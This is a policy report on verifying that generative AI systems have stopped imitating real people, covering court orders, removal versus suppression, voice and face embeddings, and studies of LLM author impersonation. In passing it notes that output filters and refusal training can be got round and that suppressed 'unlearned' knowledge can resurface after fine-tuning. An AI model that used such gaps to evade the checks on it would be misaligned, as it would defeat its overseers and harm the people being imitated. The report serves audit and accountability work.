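# Verifying that an AI model has stopped imitating a specific person

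## Orders to stop imitating a person, and how models come to do it

Imitation here means speech, pictures, video or writing from a generative AI system that is presented as a particular real person's, or that people recognise as that person's voice, face, prose or manner. The target person is the individual whom an order protects from imitation. Courts now regularly order companies to stop imitating someone, and some companies stop voluntarily after a complaint. Someone then has to check whether the imitation has ended, which is hard because a system can come to imitate a person in several ways, and a company that prevents one may not prevent the others.

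On 30 September 2026 the Tokyo District Court ruled on a suit by Kenjiro Tsuda, a voice actor known for his baritone and leading parts in anime series such as *Jujutsu Kaisen*. An anonymous TikTok account called "Nanami", after one of his characters, had posted more than 180 videos about urban legends and the paranormal, whose AI-generated narrator sounded very much like him. Yamaguchi reports in *Tokyo court grants legal protection to human voices in AI clone case* that viewers often remarked on the likeness. In *Lawsuit Filed in Japan against AI-Generated Voice Use*, Jiji Press described the suit, which Tsuda filed in November 2025, as probably the first of its kind in the country.

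In Tsuda's case, the presiding judge, Aya Takahashi, called the human voice "symbolic of individual personality, just like one's portrait", and held that using it without permission, with an obvious intention to exploit its commercial appeal, infringes publicity rights, which protect the commercial value of a person's identity. No Japanese court had acknowledged a right to one's own voice before. But the court dismissed Tsuda's demand to delete the videos because the account had already closed.

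The closure also meant that nobody had to establish which model made the voice, whether recordings of Tsuda had gone into it, or whether the uploader could make the same voice again under a new account name. TikTok reportedly no longer had the data on its servers (Amber V, 2026, *Voice actor Kenjiro Tsuda's lawsuit over AI voice cloning dismissed*). Its side had argued that the narrator was a "generic male voice", and pointed to the uploader's statement on another website that the AI had learned from recordings of a friend. If the friend exists and sounds like Tsuda, the model may contain nothing of Tsuda's to remove, even though listeners would still hear Tsuda.

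A day later the Bombay High Court made a broader order for the Indian film actor Samantha Ruth Prabhu. Her suit names 18 defendants, among them Google, Meta, Amazon, several AI developers and the government bodies that would help enforce an order. Her lawyer complained of morphed photographs, obscene AI-generated videos and audio, and interactive chatbots that objectified her. Justice Madhav Jamdar ordered the removal of the content she had identified (Mahajani, *Bombay HC Orders Takedown Of Samantha Ruth Prabhu Deepfakes*, 2026). He also barred AI platforms, online shops and digital media companies from using her name, image and voice without permission (CINA Radio, *Samantha Ruth Prabhu wins big in Bombay High Court*, 2026). The order is provisional, and the next hearing is on 10 December 2026.

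Anyone can check the removal by opening the links. The ban on use is harder to check. A developer that trained an AI model on thousands of pictures of Prabhu might be "using" her image whenever the model runs, only when a user asks for her by name, or only when the model produces a recognisable picture of her. The press accounts of the order mention no test for deciding which of these counts as use.

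### Content, product features and models

The difficulty of verifying compliance depends largely on what an order addresses. Tsuda's suit concerned content, specifically videos that a particular user had posted. Two Indian orders of November 2026 also mostly address content. In one, the Bombay High Court told shopping sites and social media platforms to halt the misuse of the actor Ananya Panday's name, image and voice and to take down offensive material (Joshi, 2026, *Bombay High Court grants relief to Ananya Panday in personality rights suit*). The other, from Delhi, concerned sexually explicit AI-generated content, impersonation and merchandise (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Delhi High Court Protects Kriti Sanon’s Personality Rights*). A dead link is good evidence of compliance with a takedown order, but it provides no evidence about the tool that made the video.

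Parties can disagree even about whether infringing links have been taken down. Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court questions legality of AI tools that simulate celebrity personalities* describes a hearing in a suit by the actor Shilpa Shetty. Lawyers for Google, the GIF platform Tenor and an AI chatbot site told the court that their clients had taken down every infringing link reported to them. Shetty's lawyer disputed this, and the judge, Sharmila Deshmukh, allowed Shetty to file an application alleging non-compliance. Deshmukh also asked what right a company has to let the public chat with an AI version of an actor who never agreed to it. The company's lawyer answered that it followed an algorithm that needed no permission from celebrities, and the judge told the company to file a detailed reply.

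That exchange was about a product feature, and a court had already made an order at that level in *Sonakshi Sinha v. Character Technologies Inc* (Delhi High Court, 2026). The main target was Character.AI, where users build and talk to chatbots. According to the pleading by Sinha, an actor, a chatbot's maker can write 500 characters describing its personality and another 4,096 about the scene, and can upload audio clips from which the service produces a speaking voice. Several chatbots on Character.AI and a similar site, Janitor AI, impersonated Sinha, and some produced obscene output. On 20 March 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh provisionally restrained the companies from exploiting Sinha's name, image, voice, likeness or any other attribute of her persona, in an order that expressly mentioned AI chatbots.

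The verifiable part of the Sinha order is narrower. The companies had to disable, block or take down the web addresses listed in her complaint, according to SCC Online's *Delhi High Court protects Sonakshi Sinha’s Personality Rights*, and Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Restrains Use Of Sonakshi Sinha’s Persona Via AI* gives the deadline as 36 hours. Neither account mentions a duty to remove the character builder or the voice upload. A user could therefore enter the same 500 characters again and get much the same chatbot at a new address. The order's general restraint forbids this, but checking the listed addresses would not detect it.

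Orders that limit what a model itself can produce are much harder to find. The closest is probably the Bombay High Court's order in *Asha Bhosle v. Mayk Inc* (2025). Counsel for Bhosle, a singer, said that Mayk's website converted any recording into the voice of a chosen celebrity, so anyone could make her "sing" any song. Justice Arif Doctor took the provisional view that merely making such a tool available without the celebrity's permission violates personality rights. He was following the same court's 2024 decision for the singer Arijit Singh, which also restrained AI tool platforms, according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Bar and Bench's *Bombay High Court protects Asha Bhosle’s personality rights against AI misuse* reports that the Bhosle order restrains AI platforms from cloning her voice.

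This comes close to an order about ability, but it does not specify the method. If Mayk kept a voice model for Bhosle as a separate file, it could delete the file, or it could keep the file and take her name off the menu. Either step would stop customers from choosing her voice on the website, but only deletion would remove the means of producing it. Mayk did not appear at the hearing, so the judge had no account from the company of how its system worked.

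Legislators have gone further than judges in one area. Since 1 August 2026 Minnesota has banned apps and websites that let users generate sexualised images of real people without their consent, with fines of up to $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, sued, but the federal judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. He described it as a choice to prohibit the provision of tools, in a passage quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026). The state can fine companies while the case continues, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). However, the law covers only one kind of image and applies to all real people rather than a list of names, so a company whose filter caught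 every such image would presumably comply without changing its model.

As of early December 2026, no published order appears to require a developer to make a model incapable of imitating a named person. An unpublished one may exist, since provisional orders do not always reach the law reports. Regulators have ordered companies to destroy whole models, but those orders concerned how the companies had obtained the data.

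The legal grounds for an order matter for verification because they set different thresholds. The most common ground is publicity or personality rights. In India, Jamdar tied these rights to the constitutional protections of free expression, life and personal liberty, and added performers' moral rights under section 38B of the Copyright Act. The Bombay court's test in the Singh case was whether the public can identify the plaintiff and whether the use is for commercial gain. Japan has no statute that directly protects the voice, so Tsuda relied on publicity rights and the Unfair Competition Prevention Act. In the United States, *Is This Real?*, a survey by the law firm Wiley Rein dated 1 September 2026, describes a growing number of state laws that impose civil and criminal liability for AI replicas, in addition to the older right of publicity. Some state statutes define a "digital replica"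 strictly. *Deepfakes* (Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces New York's definition, which requires a likeness so close that a layperson "would not be able to readily distinguish" it from the real voice or appearance. California and Illinois also stress realism. A cartoonish but unmistakable imitation could fall outside New York's definition and still infringe a right that depends on whether the person is identifiable. Data protection is a separate ground. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of personal data in certain circumstances, whether or not anyone has imitated them, but lawyers still dispute how far that right applies to a trained model.

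### Where an imitation comes from

A generative model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, which are set by training. During training, a computer has the model predict a missing or damaged part of an example, measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this an enormous number of times. When people later use the model, the weights normally stay fixed while the prompt varies. The prompt is everything the model receives with a request, including the user's words, any attached file, and instructions that the company adds out of sight. Fine-tuning changes the weights through a further, shorter round of training on a small, chosen set of examples. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machine and fine-tune it. These are called open-weight models. An order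 against the developer does not affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

Models can learn to imitate a person during training. An image model trained on thousands of captioned photographs of an actor learns to connect the name with the face, and a language model trained on a columnist's work can write a passable column. This can happen without anyone intending it, because it follows from getting better at predicting the data, and it tends to work best for people who appear in the data often. The weights that help to produce one actor's face also help to produce other faces, which is why deleting a person from a finished model is a research problem. Fine-tuning can add someone whom the original training barely covered. The consumer services that Binker Cosen and colleagues describe include systems trained on a customer's earlier writing to draft messages in the customer's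 name, and an Apple feature that makes a synthetic voice from the user's own recordings. Anyone who has a stranger's recordings can use the same procedure on them.

A model can also imitate someone from a reference sample, which is a recording, photograph or text by the target person that a user supplies with the request. Many voice-cloning systems work this way. The model is trained on recordings of many speakers and learns how voices differ in pitch, timbre, accent and pace. Given a short clip of someone new, it extracts those characteristics and generates new speech that has them. The model's weights do not change, and the target person may never have appeared in the training data. Character.AI's voice upload, as the Sinha pleading describes it, appears to work this way, although the order does not explain how it was built.

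The rest of the imitation comes from the product around the model. A company, or a user of its service, can write a persona instruction (speak as this actor, mention these films, flirt), put the actor's name at the top of the window and add a photograph. The instruction goes into the prompt before anything the user types. The displayed name and photograph never pass through the model, but they help persuade people that they are talking to the actor. The product is also the easiest part to change. In 2024 OpenAI announced that it would stop using one of ChatGPT's voices after the actor Scarlett Johansson said that it sounded "eerily similar" to hers. Yamaguchi mentions this episode in connection with the Tsuda case. Removing a voice from a menu stops users from choosing it, but does not show what the speech model can still do with another instruction or clip.

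A celebrity chatbot can draw on all of this at once. Its name and picture can come from the product, its voice from an uploaded clip, and its facts and turns of phrase from training. It is harder to tell how the "Nanami" narrator was made. The uploader might have fine-tuned a model on Tsuda's performances or given a general voice-cloning system a few seconds of audio from *Jujutsu Kaisen*, or the uploader's account of the friend might be true. The videos might sound the same in every case, but a court would need a different order for each to prevent another video.

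Companies have four main remedies, which they can combine. Renaming removes the person's name from an imitation but leaves the rest of the system unchanged. This remedy is relevant to the dispute over the writing assistant Grammarly's use of real writers' names. Filtering adds a check outside the model that blocks or alters prompts or outputs. Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or abilities, without retraining it from the start. Exact retraining repeats the training without the target person's data.

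Renaming changes only the product. A filter can in principle catch an imitation from any source, but the model can still produce what the filter blocks. This is called suppression. Unlearning and exact retraining change the weights, but neither gives any assurance about a model that can copy a voice absent from its training data using a clip that a user uploads.

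## What it can mean for a model to have stopped

A company that says it has stopped an imitation could be making any of four claims: that it no longer attaches the person's name to anything, that imitations no longer reach users, that the model can no longer produce them, or that nothing in the model derives from the person's data. This report calls these the name, output, ability and data conditions. The first concerns the product, the second the whole system including its filters, the third the model alone, and the fourth how the company trained the model. An auditor who has checked one condition has usually learned little about the others.

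### The four conditions

A company meets the name condition when nothing in the product or its outputs attributes them to the target person. Renaming is meant only to meet this condition. The TikTok account that used a voice like Kenjiro Tsuda's used the name of one of his characters, and viewers still recognised him. If Mayk had relabelled Asha Bhosle's voice "Female vocal 7", its customers would still have heard Bhosle.

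The output condition holds when no user receives an imitation. Filters are meant to meet this condition. Suppose a company adds a face-recognition check to its image generator and discards every picture of Samantha Ruth Prabhu. Users receive no pictures of her, but the generator still produces them. An engineer who runs the generator without the check can still get them. So can anyone who downloads the weights, because an open-weight model cannot enforce a filter on its own, as Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*.

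The ability condition is harder to state, because "cannot" is too strong. A language model writes by scoring every possible next word fragment and converting the scores into probabilities. The usual conversion, called softmax, gives every fragment, and therefore every finite text, a probability above zero. Operators often exclude the least likely fragments, but they can change that setting without changing the weights. So no such model is strictly unable to write like a given columnist. A usable definition has to specify which kinds of input the tester may use, how many attempts are allowed, and whether the tester may train the model further. The model meets the condition if, without its filters, it produces no recognisable imitation within those limits.

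Whether a model appears to have stopped can depend on how many times an auditor prompts it. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued the music generator Suno over six songs. According to the judgment of LG München I (2026), the regional court in Munich, GEMA's side entered an identical prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan", but only four times for "Mambo No. 5". GEMA picked the most striking output for each song. An auditor who made only four attempts might have reached a different view of "Atemlos", though GEMA maintained that the outputs from its other attempts also infringed.

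Machine unlearning aims to meet the ability condition. A model can meet that condition while the person's data still affects its weights. For example, a local columnist's forty articles might be among billions of pages of training text. They would have slightly changed the model's weights even if it was never able to write recognisably like her. She would have no imitation to complain about, but she might still want her data erased.

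The data condition requires the weights to come from a training run that left out the person's data. Exact retraining aims to meet this condition, but it does not guarantee the ability condition. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set held no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but the model still drew a recognisable Mickey when prompted with his name, because he appeared in people's own photographs, for instance from Disney World. The example is slightly weaker than it first appears because the model had seen Mickey, but it shows how deleting data by source or licence can miss other pictures of the same subject. For an actor, these could be fans' snapshots that remain after the press photographs are deleted. A voice cloner that works from an uploaded clip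 is a cleaner counterexample, because it can imitate someone whose data was never in its training set.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing information from a model is not a well-defined operation. An administrator can delete a database record from the place where it is stored, but training spreads an example's effect across the model's weights, mixed with the effects of everything else, and nobody can cleanly pick it out. In practice, "removal" means taking examples out of the dataset and training a new model, which researchers call the "gold standard."

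They use the quotation marks because they distinguish between kinds of information. Observed information was in the training data, such as a sentence containing Susan's phone number. Latent information was not, but the model can derive it. If one text places Carlos at Susan's house on Thursday and another places Susan in Philadelphia, the model can work out where Carlos will be. They also describe higher-order concepts, which are complex combinations of the other two, such as "Spiderman", "Marie Curie", an artistic style and the notion of a person. Removal applies only to observed information. A real individual's likeness looks much more like a higher-order concept, because no single photograph contains it and the model builds it up from many. Deleting a particular list of files is therefore not the same as deleting the likeness.

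Someone still has to list what should be removed, and every choice is debatable. For a person who wants their pictures out of an image model's training data, Bogen and colleagues ask whether the list should cover only solo portraits, or also family photographs and pictures in which the person stands in the background. A short list leaves material from which the model can rebuild the face, while a long one removes other things too. For example, to be sure of removing Spiderman, a developer might have to delete comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form.

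The alternative, suppression, targets a model's outputs. Bogen and colleagues use the term broadly, for both filters and extra training that makes an unwanted output less likely, and they count most methods presented as unlearning for generative AI as suppression. Experiments are needed to show whether such training destroys an ability or only hides it. Bogen and colleagues cite one case in which further training on harmless, unrelated text brought back a model's supposedly unlearned answers about biohazards.

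Removal and suppression can also conflict, because a filter has to recognise what it blocks. If a company deletes every picture of Prabhu from its training data and then installs a check for her face, the check needs pictures of her or measurements taken from them. The model might then meet the data condition while the system around it permanently stores her biometric data. The whole system probably cannot meet both conditions.

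The argument is mostly conceptual. It shows that no removal method can guarantee the absence of a likeness, but not that every method will leave a usable one behind. Whether a usable likeness remains matters more to someone like Tsuda. Bogen and colleagues advise judges to ask whether a developer took reasonable steps and not to expect perfect results. That seems sensible, but judges would still have to decide which steps are reasonable.

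### Four hard cases

The definitions look tidy when the model learned a famous face from captioned photographs. Less convenient systems put more strain on them.

| System | Name | Output | Ability | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A voice cloner that never trained on the person and copies the voice from three seconds of audio | Met, unless someone adds the name | Not met once a user uploads a clip | Not met if the test allows clips | Met |
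| A model that could imitate the person, behind a filter that never lets it | Met | Met | Not met | Usually not met |
| A model that discusses the person's life but will not speak as them | Met | Met | Depends on the prompts tried | Not met |
| A voice like the person's that belongs to someone else | Met, unless someone adds the name | Disputed | Disputed | Met |

Whether the voice cloner passes depends on whether an uploaded clip counts as a permitted input. If the tester may type only text, it passes for every living person, which makes the result worthless to Tsuda, and if clips count, it fails for every living person. No part of the model is specific to Tsuda, so an engineer can't remove his voice from it. The company can switch off cloning for everybody, or it can add a filter that compares each upload with Tsuda's voice and refuses a match. The sensible reading is that clips count,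 because listeners hear the same voice wherever the model got it. But then the model may be unable to meet the ability condition for one named person unless the company gives up cloning.

If a model can still imitate the person but a filter blocks it, the claim that it never will is doubtful because it is a prediction about the company. The company has to keep the filter working through every update, and in every product built on the model, for as long as the order lasts. It would not have to promise this if the model were truly unable to imitate the person. Training a model to refuse falls somewhere in between. The refusal comes from the weights, so a tester who tries only ordinary requests will find no imitation, but a tester who is allowed to try tricks might.

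The name condition has to concern attribution rather than mention, because a model can discuss Bhosle's career while declining to speak as her, just as a biography can name its subject often without imitating her. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, though. If asked what a columnist would think of a new tax, a model might answer in the third person and then add three paragraphs in her style inside quotation marks. Those paragraphs are an imitation, and an auditor who looks only at the commentary around them will miss it. The data condition also fits this case poorly. The model knows about Bhosle's career because it trained on text about her, so retraining it without all such text would leave it unable to discuss her. A court that wants the model to remain able to provide biographical information should not require that retraining.

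The soundalike is the hardest case because sound alone does not settle whether the output condition holds. If the "Nanami" voice really came from the uploader's friend, a filter that blocked voices like Tsuda's would have blocked the friend's too. And because the Tokyo court's reasoning depended on commercial exploitation, the same audio could be infringing when posted on an account named after an anime character and harmless in the friend's own wedding video.

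A defendant might try to settle it with the data condition instead by training a model without the plaintiff's recordings and showing that it produces the same voice. Bogen and colleagues consider the equivalent argument in copyright, where independent creation is a defence, and reject it as tempting but wrong. It is very hard to be sure that the comparison model contains no copies or derivatives of the plaintiff's work. The plaintiff cannot safely rely on the reverse experiment either, because two training runs on the same data can produce models with significantly different outputs. Where the legal test is whether the public can identify the person, even a perfect experiment about the voice's origins would probably be irrelevant.

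### Whether suppression is enough

A company with a good filter can argue that it doesn't need to do anything else, because the order forbids representing the person, representation happens only in outputs, and the filter stops those outputs. On this argument, the company has complied whatever its model's weights might still be able to do.

It is mostly right that orders forbid representation. The orders protecting Tsuda's Indian counterparts restrain the use or exploitation of a name, face or voice. Bogen and colleagues have doubts about suppression, but they think it is what the parties really care about in many cases. They also cite a 2019 precedent in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what Google must do when someone asks it to drop links from searches for their name. The court called for measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage"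 people in the EU from finding the links that way, but did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data.

Whether a demand is an exception depends on its wording. A demand for erasure is one, since it is not about representation. The provisional view in Bhosle's case, that merely offering a tool for cloning a celebrity's voice violates her rights, may not be an exception. A tool that reliably refuses to clone her voice is arguably not a tool for cloning it, so a filter might satisfy that order too.

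The claim that representation happens only in outputs has met more resistance in copyright law. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (11 November 2025), LG München I ruled on GEMA's suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Nobody disputed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and got recognisable lyrics back without any online search. OpenAI objected that a user can provoke almost any output. It submitted a riddle of thirteen small tasks, such as giving the result of six times six and the surname of a goalkeeper, whose answers together formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle helped GEMA, because it had to steer the chatbot to every word. GEMA's questions had supplied none of the lyrics, so the judges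 concluded that the texts had to be in the model.

The court then held that memorisation in the weights is itself a reproduction under copyright law. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's English account, gives the central sentence as "The song lyrics at issue are reproducibly fixed in the models." The court reached this conclusion even though nobody could point to a separate record of each song. The judges compared the weights with an MP3 file, which is still a copy although it discards part of the sound, and with a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information through the file. They also held that there would be a copy however hard the text was to extract, even if perceiving it required full access to the model's parameters.

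The order therefore prohibits copies in the model and, separately, copies in the outputs. A filter that caught every lyric would satisfy only the second prohibition. The court also refused OpenAI a six-month transition period. The judges reasoned that OpenAI had known of the complaint for over a year and could have trained a new model in that time, since OpenAI itself said that training one takes six months. They evidently regarded training a new model as a realistic way to comply.

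The Munich ruling concerns copyright in song lyrics, and its reasoning does not carry over easily to likeness. European copyright covers reproduction in any form, whereas the publicity rights in the Tsuda and Bhosle cases concern use. The court also distinguished copying a whole text from extracting patterns such as word choice and grammar, which may enter the weights without infringing copyright. A face that a model has assembled from thousands of photographs, or a prose style from hundreds of columns, looks more like a pattern. If a model had memorised a particular photograph of Prabhu, the court's reasoning would apply to the copyright in that photograph, which often belongs to the photographer. The reasoning applies even less to a voice cloner that works from an upload, because the user supplies the voice, much as OpenAI's riddle supplied the lyrics.

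The case included a personality claim, which GEMA lost. GEMA had complained that the chatbot credited garbled lyrics to the songwriters. The court held that these were still adaptations of the writers' own songs, not someone else's work under their names, and that the effect on their professional lives was not grave enough. This ruling does not address models that hold a person's voice or face.

Even for lyrics, it is unsettled whether a model contains a copy. An appeal was pending in April 2026, and Förster (2026) shows that German scholars are divided. One finds the idea of a copy in the model convincing at its core, while another objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work. The same Munich court repeated its position against Suno in July 2026, banning the storage of the songs in a model's parameters and, separately, their appearance in outputs. The Freelance's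 *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that this directly contradicts a British ruling in the picture agency Getty's suit against Stability AI. The British court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store protected works in its weights and so is not itself an infringing copy, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*.

Representation can also happen outside the model's outputs. A check on those outputs would miss the actor's name and photograph at the top of a chat window. A user can also take a clip of an unremarkable baritone, which any voice filter would let through, and post it under Tsuda's name. Bogen and colleagues point out that controlling a model's outputs does not control what people do with them. A company can fairly say that the user is responsible for the mislabelled clip, but the company is responsible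 for what its own chat window shows.

The remaining claim is that the filter stops the outputs. Filters miss some imitations and block some innocent material, and testers can measure how often each happens. If the service runs on the company's own servers and the order concerns what users see, a filter with a low enough error rate seems to satisfy the order. A court can accept some leakage, as the European judges did when they accepted serious discouragement as enough. It would help if the court said how much leakage it would accept, but the published accounts of the Sinha and Bhosle orders contain no figure.

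## How imitation is recognised and measured

A court can't set a limit on leakage unless someone can count imitations, which requires deciding whether each output is one. People who know the target person can do this, but an audit may produce thousands of outputs, so software usually sorts them first. The method is much the same for faces, voices and writing. A neural network turns each sample into a list of numbers, and a formula measures how close two lists are. Persona is harder to reduce to numbers, so auditors have to rely on human judges or other language models.

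### Faces and voices

A voice recognition network learns from many recordings labelled with the speaker's name. Training adjusts it until it turns clips of one speaker into similar lists of numbers and clips of different speakers into dissimilar ones. Engineers call such a list an embedding and treat it as a vector, an arrow with a direction. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) compared eleven speech networks with human listeners. Six of the networks were built to recognise speakers, and their embeddings each contained between 192 and 512 numbers. Face recognition networks learn to turn photographs into embeddings in the same way.

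The usual way to compare two embeddings **a** and **b** is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose a toy network produces only three numbers, and a genuine recording of Tsuda gives (4, 3, 0) while a second clip gives (3, 4, 0). The numerator is 4×3 + 3×4 + 0×0 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the match threshold is 0.70, the system classifies both clips as the same person. The table adds three more invented clips.

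| Clip compared with (4, 3, 0) | Embedding | Similarity | Result at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuda on another day | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 | Match |
| Tsuda whispering | (4, 0, 3) | 0.64 | False non-match |
| A stranger with a similar voice | (5, 0, 0) | 0.80 | False match |
| Another stranger | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 | No match |

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples of the same person that score below it. Both are 50% in this example. Both depend on the threshold, so *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020), a report from the US standards agency NIST, writes them as functions of it. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false match but still misses the whisper, while lowering it to 0.60 accepts the whisper but still accepts the stranger. No threshold gets all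 four right, because the stranger scores higher than the whisper. Real systems are far more accurate, but they face the same trade-off. A company that audits itself has a reason to choose a high threshold, because fewer outputs will then count as imitations. It should therefore have to set the threshold before it generates any outputs.

The network must also have been trained to recognise identity. In *AI system behavior on images involving personal data and IP rights*, Muzychuk, Vysotska and colleagues gave four image generators trademarks that depicted people. They scored how closely the resulting pictures matched the trademarks using CLIP, a general-purpose network that responds to what a picture shows and how it is composed. For two of the generators, pictures "inspired by" a trademark scored closer to it on average than pictures meant to be slight redrawings. A CLIP score can be high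 because both pictures show a smiling woman in a hat, even if they are different women.

Even a good identity network does not measure what people hear. Tang and Groh collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners, who heard pairs of clips of 100 American public figures and said whether both came from the same speaker. When a voice clone was paired with a real recording of its source, listeners heard different people in 41% of responses. They also heard different people in 31% of responses to two genuine recordings of one person, so cloning itself seems to account for only about ten percentage points of the 41%. When the clips were real recordings of two different speakers of the same gender, age bracket and accent group, listeners heard one person in 26% of responses.

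Participants were easier to convince in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), where they judged an AI-generated voice to have the same identity as its real counterpart about 80% of the time. The rate probably varies a lot with the speakers and the cloning tool, and may also vary with how well listeners know the voice. In 78% of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener failed to pick the first speaker's name from a short list, whereas many viewers of the "Nanami" videos evidently knew Tsuda's voice well.

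The best of the eleven networks explained 61% of the variation in listeners' answers that any score could explain. With a cutoff tuned to listeners, its answers matched the majority's on 79% of pairs, more often than most individual listeners' did. But on the task it was built for, its error rate was 12% at the threshold where its two kinds of error were equally common. Four other networks had rates below 2% and predicted listeners' answers no better. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide to how closely a network's scores match what the public hears.

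At high similarity scores, listeners also said "same" less often for synthetic voices than the pattern for real recordings predicted. An auditor who sets the threshold on real speech will therefore probably count some clones as imitations that listeners would not recognise. Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, found that widely used voice embeddings mainly capture timbre and pitch range and neglect rhythm. If fans recognise an actor mostly by his delivery, a network might also miss an imitation that they would recognise immediately.

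### Ten false alarms in a thousand

A verifier is a system that decides whether two samples come from the same person. Suppose an auditor asks a speech model for 1,000 clips that have nothing to do with Tsuda, such as recipes and weather reports, and compares each with his voice using a verifier that has a 1% false match rate. The verifier will flag about 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 clips, even though none of them imitates him. If the errors are independent, the number flagged will usually fall between 4 and 16.

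Suppose that five of the 1,000 clips are imitations and the verifier catches 90% of them. It flags four or five imitations and about ten other clips, so roughly seven flags in ten are false. A model producing no imitations could also reach the total of 14 or 15 flags by chance. The auditor therefore has to listen to the flagged clips, or run the same test on a model known not to imitate the person and compare the counts.

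The 1% figure is an average over many pairs of people, and it may be badly wrong for a particular target. If a model's default narrator happens to sound like Tsuda, the verifier could flag nearly every clip in that voice, and testing 1,000 clips would not correct the error. Error rates can also differ between demographic groups. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes tests that measured demographic differences in nearly 200 face recognition algorithms. For Tsuda, an auditor should measure false matches on other Japanese men with deep voices.

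When police don't double-check a face match, they can arrest the wrong person. By March 2026 there were at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States tied to face misidentification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In one case, police detained Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

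### Writing

Authorship verification asks whether the same person wrote two texts. A neural network trained on many writers' posts turns each text into an embedding that is meant to reflect writing style more than topic. Researchers often report the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is one minus their cosine similarity, so a smaller number means a closer match.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast this way in December 2025 and January 2026. They first tried six verification networks on pairs of reviews by 2,144 Amazon customers. The networks' AUC, which measures how well a score separates two groups, ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. In the best network, LUAR-MUD, the average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same customer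 and 0.371 between two by different customers. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair. The best thresholds for the other five networks ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, so a threshold can't be interpreted unless the auditor also names the network.

Gupta and Ishihara then chose the 100 customers whose reviews were most alike in style. They gave each model three reviews by one customer and asked it to write a new one, of 600 to 900 words, about a different kind of product. They used a simple prompt with only an instruction to learn the style, and a more complex one with a list of features, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and a ban on copying. Each model wrote 400 reviews. An impersonation counted as successful if its distance from the customer's own reviews was below the threshold.

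Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 2.5% and Grok 1.5%, while the other three never did. The complex prompt made little difference for most models but made Grok considerably worse.

Much of Gemini's lead came from copying. With the simple prompt, 743 of its sentences exactly matched sentences in the samples, and with the prompt that forbade copying, 690 still did. When Gupta and Ishihara compared two sets of each customer's own reviews, they found only 58 exact matches. One customer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", which Gemini turned into "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part". Copying like this raises the LUAR-MUD score as if it were similarity in style. Readers might also recognise a writer from copied sentences, so an auditor should count them, but separately. A filter that compares outputs with a columnist's published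 articles could catch copied sentences but would miss new ones written in her style.

Customers who wrote most consistently were the easiest to mimic. The correlation between a customer's inconsistency and the imitation's distance from the target was 0.66 for Gemini and positive for every model, though not statistically significant for DeepSeek. An unusual style made no reliable difference. A columnist who always writes the same way may therefore be easier to imitate than one whose prose is odd but varied. However, part of the correlation is probably geometric, because the same network measured both consistency and success, and no text can be close to three samples that are far from one another.

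The low success rates shouldn't reassure the columnist much, because the models are now about a year old, were given only three samples and were not fine-tuned. Alperin and colleagues, whose 2025 study Gupta and Ishihara cite, reached success rates of up to 78% with more strategic attacks on verification systems. Generated reviews also showed traces of the model that wrote them, enough for a classifier to recognise human-written reviews with over 95% accuracy. A text can therefore score as unlike the columnist's writing because it sounds like GPT, even though a reader who notices the jokes and opinions still thinks of her. Gupta and Ishihara warn that a text that fails verification may still fool ordinary readers.

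### Persona

A chatbot can imitate a person's opinions and manner, and it can claim to be that person. That claim is the easiest to check, because an auditor can search the outputs for sentences such as "I'm Asha Bhosle". Checking opinions and manner requires a judge who knows what the person is like.

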